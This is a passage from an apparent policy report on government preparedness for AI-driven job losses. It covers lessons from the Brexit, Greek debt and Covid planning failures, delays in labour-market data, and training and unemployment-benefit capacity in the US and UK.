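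In 2011, the new European Banking Authority repeated the test. According to the official summary reprinted by beSpacific, banks this time also had to set aside more money against government bonds in the banking book. The test was tougher than the previous one but much milder than what followed. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Six days after the results came out in July, euro-area leaders agreed that private holders of Greek bonds should take losses.

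Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that had passed the test comfortably, needed a rescue in October, largely because it could no longer borrow short-term. In December, the authority valued government bonds at market prices and put the capital shortfall at about €115 billion. It had also raised its capital requirement, so the difference between the two figures overstates the earlier test's error.

Greece's restructuring covered about €200 billion of bonds. Greek banks lost about €38 billion, more than their total capital, and the state had to borrow to rebuild them. Banks in Cyprus lost more than €4 billion, which contributed to the country's need for a rescue in 2013. A harsher test in 2010 could not have saved the Greek banks, since neither they nor their government could have raised that much money. It might have helped banks in other countries that still had time to sell their Greek bonds or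 raise capital.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Britain had planned for pandemics, and ministers had not promised that there would never be a coronavirus pandemic. The government's 2017 public risk register allowed for between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths from an influenza pandemic, but only up to 100 from a new infectious disease of another kind. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

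A coronavirus epidemic was on the UK's list of risks, but the estimate was so low that it gave no reason to build a large testing system or plan for closing schools. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 Report* (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its preparations were inadequate for the one that came. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. Hallett said in her statement on the report that ministers neither applied the strategy nor adapted it when Covid-19 arrived.

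Hallett's explanation centres on scientific advice rather than reassuring speeches. NHS Providers (2024), summarising the findings, reports that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific advice and often failed to challenge it. Advisers lacked the freedom to express different views, and "groupthink" weakened their advice. Ministers did boast that Britain was among the best-prepared countries, but they were mostly repeating what experts believed, and an international index had ranked Britain second in 2019.

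This case limits how much we can blame on official claims. Experts can leave a country unprepared without a politician ruling anything out. More candid speeches would not have corrected the estimate of 100 deaths, because someone would have had to challenge the experts. In 2016, Public Health England rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, but the exercise did not change the national strategy.

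Hallett believes better plans would probably have reduced both deaths and economic damage, though nobody can say by how much. In 2018 and 2019, the government paused some of its pandemic work to free up staff to prepare for a no-deal Brexit, although some of those preparations, such as extra stocks of medicine, proved useful during the pandemic.

### Secrecy, harm and the comparison with AI

The table compares the three cases with a government that expects AI to augment workers.

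| Outcome | Why officials did not plan | Who could have planned anyway | Could they plan in secret? | Harm from planning openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave vote | The prime minister's order | Parliament could order research, and the Bank did plan | Yes, in small groups | Help for the Leave campaign |
| Greek default | Supervisors assumed that rescue loans would prevent it | National supervisors and outside economists | Yes for estimates, but hardly for raising capital | Higher borrowing costs, which could make default more likely |
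| Pandemic other than influenza | Experts expected it to be small | Any health agency | There was no need | Little beyond money and staff time |
| Rapid automation | No known order, but budget forecasts assume normal unemployment | Labour ministries, central banks and local governments | Yes for estimates, but not for new laws or large-scale hiring | Public alarm and perhaps slower adoption of AI |

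Officials can plan in secret, but they can do little else without being noticed. Heywood's team could discuss a new trade department at an away day but not hire negotiators for it. The Financial Times later reported that European and IMF officials secretly planned in 2012 for Greece to leave the euro, but a bank cannot raise billions in capital without investors noticing. A labour ministry could privately estimate how many people might claim benefits if AI replaced a million workers, but it would need public money to hire staff to pay those benefits, and legislation if its existing powers were too narrow.

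The Greek case provides the best argument for keeping quiet. If supervisors had published a test that included a default, investors might have concluded that one was coming and demanded higher interest, making the debt even harder to repay. Supervisors partly avoided this problem by publishing each bank's holdings of government bonds, which let outsiders calculate the losses from a default.

Planning for AI job losses carries much less of this risk, because a government plan does not make AI better at jobs such as accounting. The plan might frighten some households into spending less, or persuade a few employers that the state will look after the people they dismiss. It would mostly embarrass ministers who had said that AI would not replace anyone. That is closer to Cameron's problem than to Trichet's, and a weaker reason to leave the public unprotected.

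The most damaging step in the referendum case was Cameron's ban on planning, but no government is known to have forbidden its officials to plan for displacement by AI. The White House has asked for scenario planning, and Britain has published scenarios with very high unemployment. An unpublished ban is possible, since it took hearings to establish exactly what Cameron's had allowed, but there is no evidence of one. The omission in the national security strategy is a more plausible model for AI policy, because it only required officials to write down what the government wanted as if it were what would happen.

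The pandemic may be the closest match to rapid automation. Governments have plans for recessions, much as Britain had plans for influenza. In a recession, it makes sense to support people for some months until employers start hiring again. If AI had taken over the work, many of those jobs would not come back, and the same support could run out before people found another occupation. Budget forecasters could wrongly assume that the jobs would return even if no minister had ever claimed that AI complements workers.

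AI job losses may build up gradually, whereas the referendum result arrived overnight and Covid-19 spread within weeks. That would give governments time to correct a bad assumption. Greece's troubles also built up over more than two years, and officials did revise their assumptions. They counted more of the possible losses in 2011 than in 2010, then agreed to modest losses for bondholders in July 2011 and to a 50 percent cut that October. But each revision came after investors had lost more confidence. A labour ministry that waited for clear evidence of displacement before each step could fall behind in the same way, and it would have no fixed date to prepare for, as governments had with the referendum.

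## How soon official data would show rapid displacement

Governments that promise to act once they see AI replacing workers need figures that arrive in time. In UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), a written answer of 30 November, Andrew Western said that the British government was monitoring AI's potential to create jobs and to displace workers. In August, Keith Sonderling, by then the acting US labor secretary, had said in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), "The government does not have the data."

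The wait for new help has three parts:

delay = detection + decision + delivery

A government response has three stages: detection, which ends when officials can see a problem in the figures; decision, which ends when ministers or legislators approve a response; and delivery, which ends when the money reaches people. Rapid displacement would probably show up in national unemployment figures within two to four months. Showing that AI caused it in a particular occupation could take two years.

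### What each source records

*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes the main American data sources and their gaps. The table draws mostly on that brief.

| Source | What it records | When figures arrive | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | Large planned layoffs and closures | About 60 days before the layoffs | Small employers, remote workers, small rounds of cuts |
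| Benefit claims | People who file for unemployment insurance | Within a week | Contractors, people with no recent job, eligible people who do not file |
| Household survey | Whether people have or want work, with age and occupation | About three weeks after the survey week | Too few people in most single occupations |
| Job openings survey | Openings, hires and departures by industry | About five weeks after the month ends | Occupation |
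| Quarterly wage records | Each employee's pay and employer | Four to six months later | Contractors, and in most states occupation and hours |
| Occupational survey | Employment and pay by occupation | Six months to a year later | The self-employed, and sudden changes |
| Displaced worker survey | People who lost jobs in the past three years, with a broad reason | Every two years | AI as a reason |

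The official unemployment rate comes from a household survey, the Current Population Survey. It covers roughly 60,000 households, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). That is about one American household in 2,200, so even if everyone responded, the sample would include only about 100 workers from an occupation of 220,000. Chance alone could move that number by 20 in either direction. Employment in the occupation would have to fall by about a quarter between two such samples before officials could be reasonably sure the fall was real.

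If AI displaced 0.25 percent of the labour force each month, and all the losses were in the most exposed fifth of jobs, those occupations would lose about 1.25 percent of their jobs a month. The survey would take about 21 months to show a clear fall in employment in the occupation with 220,000 workers.

Grouping all the exposed occupations together would cut this to about two months, because the group would include nearly 15,000 people in the sample. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026) describes a similar tool at Australia's central bank. The tool focuses on exposed occupations, young workers and graduates. Grouping occupations this way works only if analysts have guessed correctly which ones AI will affect.

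Wage records cover nearly every employee, so they have much less sampling error. But a worker dismissed in January still has some pay in the first quarter, so the first full quarter without pay is April to June. With a lag of four to six months, researchers would not see the gap until sometime between October and December. Some states now also collect job titles and hours. If every state did, analysts could follow individual occupations with far more precision, though still months late.

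The occupational survey is slower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combines three years of employers' responses for each estimate, which smooths out sudden changes. Parker's *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* reports that employment in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2 percent while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Those figures came out in 2026 but covered the year to May 2025.

Britain has faster payroll figures. Employers send pay records to the tax authority when they pay staff, and it publishes a first estimate of the number of employees within about three weeks of the end of each month. The figures include age and industry but not occupation. Britain's household survey has bigger problems than America's. So few people responded in 2023 that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped publishing the survey's main estimates for several months.

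### Jobs that firms never advertise

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers, and 150 retire or move to other employers each year. It buys an AI system and stops replacing those who leave, so a year later it has 850 handlers. The 150 people it would have hired have lost out, but the insurer has dismissed nobody, so it has filed no layoff notice and none of its staff has claimed benefits because of the change.

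The household survey would count some of those people as unemployed, if they had looked for work in the previous month. Others would stay in education or stop looking, and the survey would not count them as unemployed. New graduates also have no last occupation to record, so nothing would connect their unemployment to insurance. The job openings survey, which only 7,000 to 8,000 American businesses answer each month, would show slightly fewer hires across the whole insurance industry.

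Online job adverts provide quicker data. The National Labor Exchange, which state workforce agencies help to run, updates its database daily. But adverts are an unreliable count of jobs. A 2024 analysis cited by Beech found that employers never intended to fill about a fifth of online listings. Beech concludes that no single source can reliably identify when firms are cutting jobs by not replacing people who leave.

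How soon officials would notice displacement depends heavily on whether firms dismiss workers or stop hiring. In the United States, displacing 0.25 percent of the labour force each month would affect about 425,000 people, or nearly 100,000 a week. New benefit claims ran at a little over 220,000 a week in 2025. If firms dismissed those workers and half of them claimed benefits, weekly claims would rise by more than a fifth, and officials would notice within about a month. If firms cut the same number of jobs by not hiring, new claims might hardly change.

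So far, the evidence points to less hiring. The economist Liya Palagashvili told senators that the figures for young workers in exposed fields fit slower hiring better than layoffs (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026). The ADP payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that firms were hiring fewer young people. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) lists the four priority indicators of participants at a Brussels workshop: junior vacancies, AI exposure and use by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and labour's share of national income.

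### From the first signs to the first payments

The table compares two responses to the same shock, in which 0.25 percent of the labour force is displaced each month. In the slow response, officials need six months to detect the problem, four to agree on a response and three to deliver it. In the fast response, three months of bad figures trigger a tested plan that needs no new decision, and payments start a month later.

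| | Slow response | Tested plan with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in months | 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 |
| Displaced before help arrives | 3.25% of the labour force | 1% |
| The same in the United States | About 5.5 million people | About 1.7 million |
| Still out of work, if 15% find a job each month | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Past 26 weeks of benefit, if nobody finds a job | 1.75% | None |

Total waiting time grows even faster than the number of people waiting. The average wait is half the delay, or 6.5 months in the slow response and two in the fast one. In the slow response, more than three times as many people wait more than three times as long, so they spend over ten times as many months in total without new help.

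Ordinary unemployment benefits would support many of these people at first, usually for up to 26 weeks in the United States. But in the slow case, those displaced in the first seven months could use up their benefits before any further support began. If none of them found work, that would be about three million Americans.

In 2020, the United States responded faster than either case. On 26 March, the Labor Department reported that 3.3 million people had claimed unemployment benefits in a week, about 12 times as many as in the week before. President Trump signed the CARES Act, which expanded those benefits, the next day. The department's inspector general later calculated how long states took, on average, to make their first payments after that:

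- 25 days for a supplement of $600 a week
- 38 days for a new benefit for self-employed people and others outside the normal system
- 50 days for extra weeks of ordinary benefit

The extra weeks of benefits are the closest of these to what people displaced by AI might need. They probably came last partly because few people had used up their ordinary benefits by then. Still, 50 days suggests that the one-month delivery in the fast response would take real preparation.

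Those are also the times until a state first paid anyone, and many claimants waited much longer. States are supposed to make 87 percent of first payments within about three weeks, but in early summer they made little more than half on time. Many of their computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's old wage, so Congress chose a flat $600, which gave most recipients more than they had earned at work. The Government Accountability Office estimates that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. In *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI*, Lee, Soroushian and colleagues recommend modernising benefit technology and fraud detection before AI puts similar stress on the system.

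If AI displaced 425,000 people a month, it would put far less pressure on benefit offices than the pandemic, when more than 20 million American jobs disappeared in April 2020 alone. But deciding on relief would be harder, because legislators could argue for months about whether AI had caused a rise in unemployment. In 2020, nobody in Congress doubted that the pandemic had caused the job losses, and the Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to none.

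The 2008 recession is a better guide to a shock that starts slowly. It began in December 2007, but the economists who officially date American recessions did not announce it until December 2008. Congress had already responded to rising unemployment with an extension of benefits, which President Bush signed at the end of June 2008. Officials who wait for proof that AI is replacing workers would be holding themselves to a stricter standard than Congress did.

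### The British institute and the American hub

Britain launched its AI Economics Institute in June 2026, with the Nobel prize-winning economist Simon Johnson as chair, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. The institute's prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), lists its main tasks as collecting evidence on AI's economic effects and developing models and scenarios. The institute is meant to link public and private data and give departments dashboards that show new developments quickly, but in June it had yet to build the systems for this.

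The economics institute's £23 million in the 2026 Budget is probably the same money as the £10 million a year in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package gave the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million. A smaller budget is reasonable for the economics institute, which needs analysts more than expensive computers, but that budget could not pay for a large new survey of workers.

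Some of the institute's data will come from employers. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), companies commit to sharing aggregated figures on how they use AI. Officials cannot use aggregated figures to trace what happened to particular workers, and firms that are quietly cutting staff have little reason to volunteer. According to its prospectus, the institute does not set policy. If the institute succeeds, it will shorten the time needed to detect displacement, but ministers will still have to decide how to respond, and departments will have to carry out those decisions.

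The American equivalent, the AI Workforce Research Hub, has taken longer to set up. It did not launch in January as promised, and in August Beech still described it as planned. But by then the Labor Department had signed data-sharing agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and Sonderling promised to publish the findings.

AI companies can see which tasks their customers give to a model, often within days, but they usually cannot see whether a customer then laid anyone off. They also have a commercial interest in how the public interprets their data. The data would be most useful if researchers could match it to wage records that include occupation.

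### Asking employers to report AI job losses

American law already requires many employers to give notice of mass layoffs. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would make them disclose whether AI was a factor. It would also require the Labor Department to set up the research hub, Roll Call reports. But the bill would require disclosure about AI only in mass layoffs, so the insurer would not have to report its 150 missing hires. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would go further by making large companies report every quarter on layoffs due to AI and on jobs they had left unfilled because of it.

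In March 2025, New York added a question to its layoff notices about whether automation, including AI, had contributed. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that no employer had said yes. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers had publicly attributed to AI. Employers may overstate AI's role to impress investors and understate it on official forms. In many cases they may not know whether AI contributed, since a firm can cut staff because of weak sales and then use AI to cover the work.

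California launched a monitoring dashboard in June 2026. The University of California's California Policy Lab helped create it (Meberg, 2026, *California becomes the first state to launch a tool monitoring AI*). This approach avoids asking employers to explain themselves, but analysts must infer the cause.

In *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, Kertai (2026) opposes new reporting duties for businesses and prefers studies and broader surveys of how AI changes work. New York's experience supports part of this case, because a form on which no employer admits to AI layoffs is nearly useless. Adding occupation to wage records seems more promising, because employers would report job titles, which they already know, without having to judge whether AI was to blame.

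### Why the gaps exist

Claims that AI complements workers might influence what governments measure. An official who expects AI to augment workers has good reason to ask who uses it and how much time it saves, and less reason to ask who lost work. Some official measures fit this pattern. The US Census Bureau does not link its survey of business AI use to workers' pay or employment. A House committee has advanced a bill to make BLS publish statistics on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*. The US Department of Labor's list of the hub's main questions includes demand for jobs and skills, AI adoption and productivity, but not displacement.

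But people who worry about displacement also produce measures like these. The Foundation for American Innovation wants better data on job losses, and proposes a yearly survey with questions on whether AI has replaced tasks or changed the size of a worker's team. Only employed people who use AI at work would answer them, so the survey would miss anyone AI had put out of work. The reason is probably practical, since people who use AI can describe what it does for them, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether software took the job.

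Governments have also asked about job losses directly. In a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget, Congress told BLS to track AI's effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement". In *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, Manning (2025) urged the White House to approve a more detailed business survey covering AI's effect on hiring. The Census Bureau data in SIEPR's brief include effects on employment. The British institute lists both augmentation and automation among the research questions in its prospectus.

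Money and falling response rates explain much more of the weakness in official data than any belief that AI complements workers. In 2024, under President Biden, BLS planned to drop about 5,000 households from the Current Population Survey to save money, until Congress found extra funds. The White House's 2026 budget then proposed cutting the bureau's funding by about 8 percent, as part of much wider cuts. In Britain, Robert Devereux's 2025 review blamed most of the problems with economic statistics on the ONS's own planning and decisions.

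The claim could have a larger effect on the decision. Suppose each month of bad figures is 1.5 times as likely if AI is causing lasting displacement as in an ordinary slowdown. An official who starts with even odds would be more than 75 percent sure of displacement after three months. One who starts with a 10 percent chance would need nine months to be that sure. If 0.25 percent of the labour force were displaced each month, another 1.5 percent would lose their jobs in the extra six months before the second official was ready to act.

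The second official may have good reasons for starting at 10 percent and would raise fewer false alarms. But a minister who had publicly ruled out replacement might also be reluctant to admit a mistake and could wait longer than the evidence justified.

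## Training and income support for displaced workers

A government can offer displaced workers training, income or jobs. The best choice depends partly on how AI affects employment.

If AI changes the tasks within jobs but leaves the jobs in place, workers mainly need new skills. A payroll clerk who learns to check an AI's output may stay in work, and a short course might be enough. If jobs disappear faster than employers create new ones, displaced clerks also need an income and more vacancies to apply for. Suppose 100 clerks lose their jobs in a town with 60 vacancies. Without training, perhaps only 40 could fill one. A good course might raise that to 60, but the other 40 would still be out of work because there would be no vacancies left.

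A government that expects augmentation therefore has good reason to buy training, and less reason to expand benefits or create jobs.

| Programme | If tasks change but jobs remain | If jobs disappear faster than new ones form |
|---|---|---|
| Short courses in using AI | Help people keep up at work | Do little for people without a job |
| Long retraining for another occupation | Helps people who need to move | Helps as long as the other occupation is hiring |
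| Help with job search | Gets people into vacancies sooner | Mostly changes who gets the vacancy |
| Unemployment benefits | Support the few who lose jobs | Support many people, until the benefits run out |
| Subsidised or public jobs | Help people whom employers overlook | Add work that employers are not offering |

Unemployment benefits are the safest choice for a government that doesn't know how many jobs AI will displace, because they cost little when few people claim them. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends strengthening them for people who lose a job for any reason. But Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other policies as well.

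### Training on offer in Britain

In January 2026, the British government raised its target for AI training from 7.5 million workers to 10 million by 2030, according to its *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026). The courses are free to every adult and teach people to use AI to draft text, create content and do admin. Some take under 20 minutes, according to Workplace Journal's *Government expands AI training programme to upskill 10 million workers* (2026). Enterprise Nation, a network for small businesses, says others take up to a day.

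The programme delivered a million courses in about its first seven months. At that pace it would deliver about nine million by the end of 2030, which is close to the target if each worker takes only one. But the number of courses does not measure whether anyone kept a job or found a better one.

Officials present this training as preparation for working alongside AI. Smith (2026), in *AI Skills Boost*, a blog post for the government agency Skills England, describes the problem as a shortage of digital and AI skills that is holding back economic growth. The launch announcement, which Creative Lancashire reprinted, says that wider use of AI could free workers from routine tasks. A 20-minute course might well help an office manager hand routine tasks to AI, but it would not prepare that manager to become an electrician.

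The January package also included £27 million to connect people with local tech jobs and create professional courses and graduate traineeships. This money seems to be part of TechFirst, a £187 million skills programme ministers announced the previous June, so it was probably not new.

Most of Britain's serious training happens outside the AI programme. England spends about £3 billion a year on apprenticeships, and around 350,000 people start one each year, though many of them already work for the employer that trains them. The youth guarantee is the measure best suited to a shortage of jobs, but older workers cannot use it. In November 2025, the Treasury set aside £820 million for the guarantee over three years, including funding for about 55,000 six-month jobs for young people who had been out of work and on benefits for 18 months.

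### Training on offer in the United States

The main federal training law is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. States and local boards use its money to provide career advice, job placement and training. The table's participant numbers cover the year to June 2025 and come from the US Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs*. The funding figures come from the department's *Program Year 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Title I Allotments* (2026).

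| Programme | People served | People trained | Funding for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, with priority for people on low incomes | 250,160 | 109,506 | $876 million |
| Dislocated Worker, mainly for people who have been laid off | 187,108 | 37,119 | $1,396 million |
| Youth | 125,531 | 34,956 | $948 million |

Only one in five people in the Dislocated Worker programme received training. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, count 6.1 million Americans in occupations, mostly clerical, that are highly exposed to AI and whose workers would find it hard to adapt. If a tenth of these people lost their jobs in a year, they would number 16 times the dislocated workers who now receive training.

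Almost none of the federal money labelled for AI is new. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) describes how the department has added AI to existing programmes. The department encouraged states in August 2025 to spend their training grants on AI skills, and in February 2026 it published an 11-page framework for teaching AI literacy, but grant recipients don't have to follow either.

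The US Department of Labor's most relevant scheme for displaced workers is Rapid Reskill, announced in June 2026. Grants of this kind normally require a specific event, such as a plant closure. The department's *Rapid Reskill Employment Recovery National Dislocated Worker Grants* (2026) instead names "the broad and accelerating economic transformation driven by AI" as the event, and says it affects workers across the whole country. Less than a year earlier, the White House had promised that AI would not replace Americans' work.

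Rapid Reskill is sensibly designed. Workers do not have to show that AI cost them their jobs, whereas Trade Adjustment Assistance required them to show that imports had. Projects should start helping people within 30 days of a layoff and place them in work or paid training within six months, mainly in manufacturing, aerospace, energy and construction. They may also pay people while they train or help them move house.

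But Rapid Reskill is small. In October, the US Department of Labor (2026) awarded $95.5 million to 20 projects in 17 states, nearly twice what it had first offered. It took the money from a reserve for displaced workers that Congress already funds every year. The department's *PY2024 Annual Summary Report* gives the cost of training a dislocated worker as $7,285, though that figure is unreliable because the department reports the same spending total for the Adult programme. At that price, Rapid Reskill could train about 13,000 people.

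Total funding for training may fall. For 2027, the White House proposed a $3.4 billion grant called Make America Skilled Again. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* reports that the grant would merge existing training programmes. Michigan Works! Southwest, a local training agency that opposes the plan, calculates that the grant would provide $1.2 billion less than the programmes it replaces. Congress rejected the same merger for 2026.

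A House subcommittee went further in June 2026, with a bill that would cut the act's main grants by 62 percent, according to NAWB, which represents local workforce boards. The bill would abolish the Youth programme and nearly all of the Adult programme, but leave the Dislocated Worker programme largely intact. The cuts would fall on the programmes that help people who have never had a steady job, at a time when AI seems to be affecting new entrants to the workforce most. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the last of its own spending bills until 16 November, six weeks into the financial year.

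The largest clearly new sum is private money. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a nonprofit, has more than $500 million to spend on education and training. A former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor launched it in June 2026. Its funding is over five times the value of the Rapid Reskill awards. The nonprofit's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which all sell AI to employers.

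### What retraining does for earnings

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study of retraining and AI. It compares people who trained under the 2014 act or its predecessor with similar people who received only help with job search. The paper's first version uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023, but it could match only 108,215 of them because many lacked occupation codes or other details.

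In the nine months after leaving the programme, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (about 14 percent) more per quarter, in 2010 dollars, than the similar workers they were matched with. Trainees who aimed for jobs that use AI heavily gained less, about $1,040 a quarter. In the paper's current version, which uses data to 2024, the gain for highly exposed workers rises from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the rise to people moving into occupations less exposed to AI.

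This is awkward for governments that mainly offer AI literacy training, because it suggests that a displaced office clerk would usually do better to train for something else, such as nursing. But the study does not cover short AI courses for employed people, which could be worthwhile for their own purpose.

The estimated gains may also be too high. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may pick people who would have done well anyway. The study matches trainees with a comparison group on age, education, past occupation and other characteristics, and the two groups had similar earnings beforehand, but it cannot match them on motivation. Nine months is also too short to show whether the gains last.

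A randomised trial avoids selection bias. The largest recent American one tested the predecessor to the 2014 act on about 35,000 people in 28 areas between 2011 and 2013. As *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) describes, it assigned people to one of three offers: basic services only, basic services plus personal help with finding a job, or both plus funding for training. The research firm Mathematica found that, over 30 months, offering personal help raised earnings, but adding the offer of training funding produced no detectable further gain.

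The trial measured the effect of offering money for training, which differs from the effect of training because many people who could have used the money did not, and others found a course without it. Thirty months is also a short time to judge a year-long course. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a larger training budget will raise earnings by as much as the matched study suggests.

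Longer courses can raise earnings, but it takes time. *Further Education During Unemployment* follows unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college. They earned less than similar people who did not enroll for about two years, then about 6 percent more in the third and fourth years. Most of the gain went to people who changed industry, particularly those who moved into health care. A displaced worker with rent to pay may not be able to wait that long, so a retraining programme also needs to provide income support.

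Some programmes do much better. In randomised trials, several courses built around a particular industry's vacancies raised earnings by more than 10 percent for years. One of the successful providers, the New York charity Per Scholas, won $2.7 million from Rapid Reskill. These programmes screen applicants carefully and need employers who are hiring, so they are hard to expand quickly. Per Scholas mainly trains people for technology jobs, and AI could reduce the number of those jobs too.

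### Why these results may not hold in a wider shock

Each of these studies compares people who were offered training with people who were not, usually while most of the labour market was healthy. If a trained worker takes a job that an untrained worker would otherwise have got, the study records a gain even though total employment has not changed. This matters little when a programme trains 37,000 people in a country of 170 million workers, but it would matter a great deal if the programme trained several million.

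A French experiment measured this effect for job placement, though not for training. Crépon and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, randomly varied across 235 local labour markets the share of young, educated job seekers who were offered intensive help. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But part of the gain came from displacing other job seekers, especially where jobs were scarce, and the programme had very little net benefit.

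Training can work better when it fills shortages. A hospital that cannot find enough nurses will hire more if more people qualify. But AI could remove many occupations at once, and millions of people might then retrain for the same few safe ones. Wages in those occupations would fall, and some of the newly trained nurses and electricians would find no work.

The evidence on how well training works in a recession is also mixed. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains when employers were badly short of staff, and concluded that training works less well in a recession. Card and colleagues' earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that it works better. Neither study covers an economy in which many of the lost jobs never return.

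### Who gets income support, and how much

American unemployment insurance pays part of a worker's former wage for a limited time, and each state sets its own rules. Britain's two main benefits for unemployed people are Jobseeker's Allowance, which depends on past National Insurance contributions, and Universal Credit, which depends on a household's income and savings.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
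|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | About a quarter of unemployed people | Most poor households qualify, but savings above £16,000 or a partner's pay can rule people out of Universal Credit |
| Typical payment | $492 a week | About £96 a week in Jobseeker's Allowance, or £425 a month in Universal Credit for a single person aged 25 or over, before help with rent or children |
| Share of median full-time pay | About 40 percent | About an eighth |
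| Maximum duration | 26 weeks in most states, 12 in a few | Six months for Jobseeker's Allowance, no limit for Universal Credit |
| Reserves | $64.9 billion in state funds | No separate reserve limits payments |

In late February 2026, 1.85 million of the about 7.5 million unemployed Americans were receiving state unemployment benefits, according to NELP's *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment*. Munis's *AI job disruption is here* reports that nearly 75 percent of unemployed people never apply, and many of them assume they don't qualify. They are often right, because the system generally excludes new graduates, people who resigned and the self-employed.

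The share receiving benefits would probably rise in a wave of layoffs, since the system was built for laid-off employees. But if firms cut jobs by not hiring, as they seem to be doing with young workers, the share could fall.

Benefits also replace little of a professional's pay. NELP reports that the maximum is $1,152 a week in Washington state and $235 in Mississippi. A displaced analyst who earned $2,000 a week would receive at most 58 percent of that in Washington and 12 percent in Mississippi. Even with low unemployment, people draw benefits for an average of 16 weeks, and 36 percent use up their entitlement, according to the US Department of Labor.

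The US Department of Labor recommends that each state hold enough in reserve to pay a year of unemployment benefits at recession levels. A state meets this standard if its reserves, as a share of total wages in the state, at least equal the average cost of benefits, also as a share of wages, in the three most expensive of the past 20 years. The department reports that 18 of 53 states and territories met the standard at the start of 2026, down from 31 just before the pandemic.

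The offices that pay the benefits are also short of money. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026) says it will get $0.9 million less from the federal government to run the system in 2026 than it did in 2004, before adjusting for inflation. Abt Global's *UI Administrative Costs Study* (2026) found that states had funding gaps before the 2008 and 2020 recessions and surpluses afterwards, so the money tends to arrive after the offices have needed it to hire and train staff.

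### If unemployment rose by five percentage points

A simple example shows how these systems would cope with a large shock. It assumes that:

- the American labour force is 170 million, so 8.5 million more people are out of work
- unemployment jumps at the start of the year and stays there
- the average benefit stays at $492 a week
- existing claimants carry on as before, at about 1.85 million

The cost depends mostly on how many of the 8.5 million qualify and for how long.

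| Case | Extra claimants | Extra cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of them receive benefits at any time, as now | 2.1 million all year | $54 billion |
| All of them qualify for 26 weeks and none finds work | 8.5 million for six months, then none | $109 billion |
| All of them qualify for 52 weeks and none finds work | 8.5 million all year | $218 billion |

The first case is closest to a hiring freeze and the second to mass layoffs, though in reality some people would find jobs and others would not claim benefits. For comparison, ordinary unemployment benefits cost $34.4 billion in 2025. The third case would need a change in the law. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes one such bill, which would provide 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent.

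In the second case, the extra cost exceeds the states' combined reserves by $44 billion. States could keep making payments by borrowing from the federal government, as more than 30 did after the 2008 recession. But they normally repay these loans by raising taxes on employers' payrolls, which makes workers more expensive to hire just when many people need jobs.

A bigger problem is that benefits in the second case end after six months unless an existing trigger or a new law extends them. By then, each person will have received about $12,800. The existing trigger usually adds 13 to 20 weeks, so support would still run out before the year was over.

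Retraining everyone instead would cost about $62 billion at $7,285 per person, or 19 times what the three federal programmes receive. Colleges could not find enough teachers within a year, and the students would still need an income while they studied.

In Britain, the same rise would put about 1.75 million more people out of work, assuming a labour force of 35 million. Paying all of them the standard Universal Credit allowance for a single person aged 25 or over for a year would cost about £8.9 billion. Help with rent and children would raise the cost, while savings and partners' earnings would reduce it. Britain could sustain these payments for as long as necessary, but only because they are so low. A displaced worker on median pay would lose most of their income in the first month, and someone with £20,000 in savings might get six months of Jobseeker's Allowance and then nothing until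 they had spent some of those savings.

### Where the preference for training comes from

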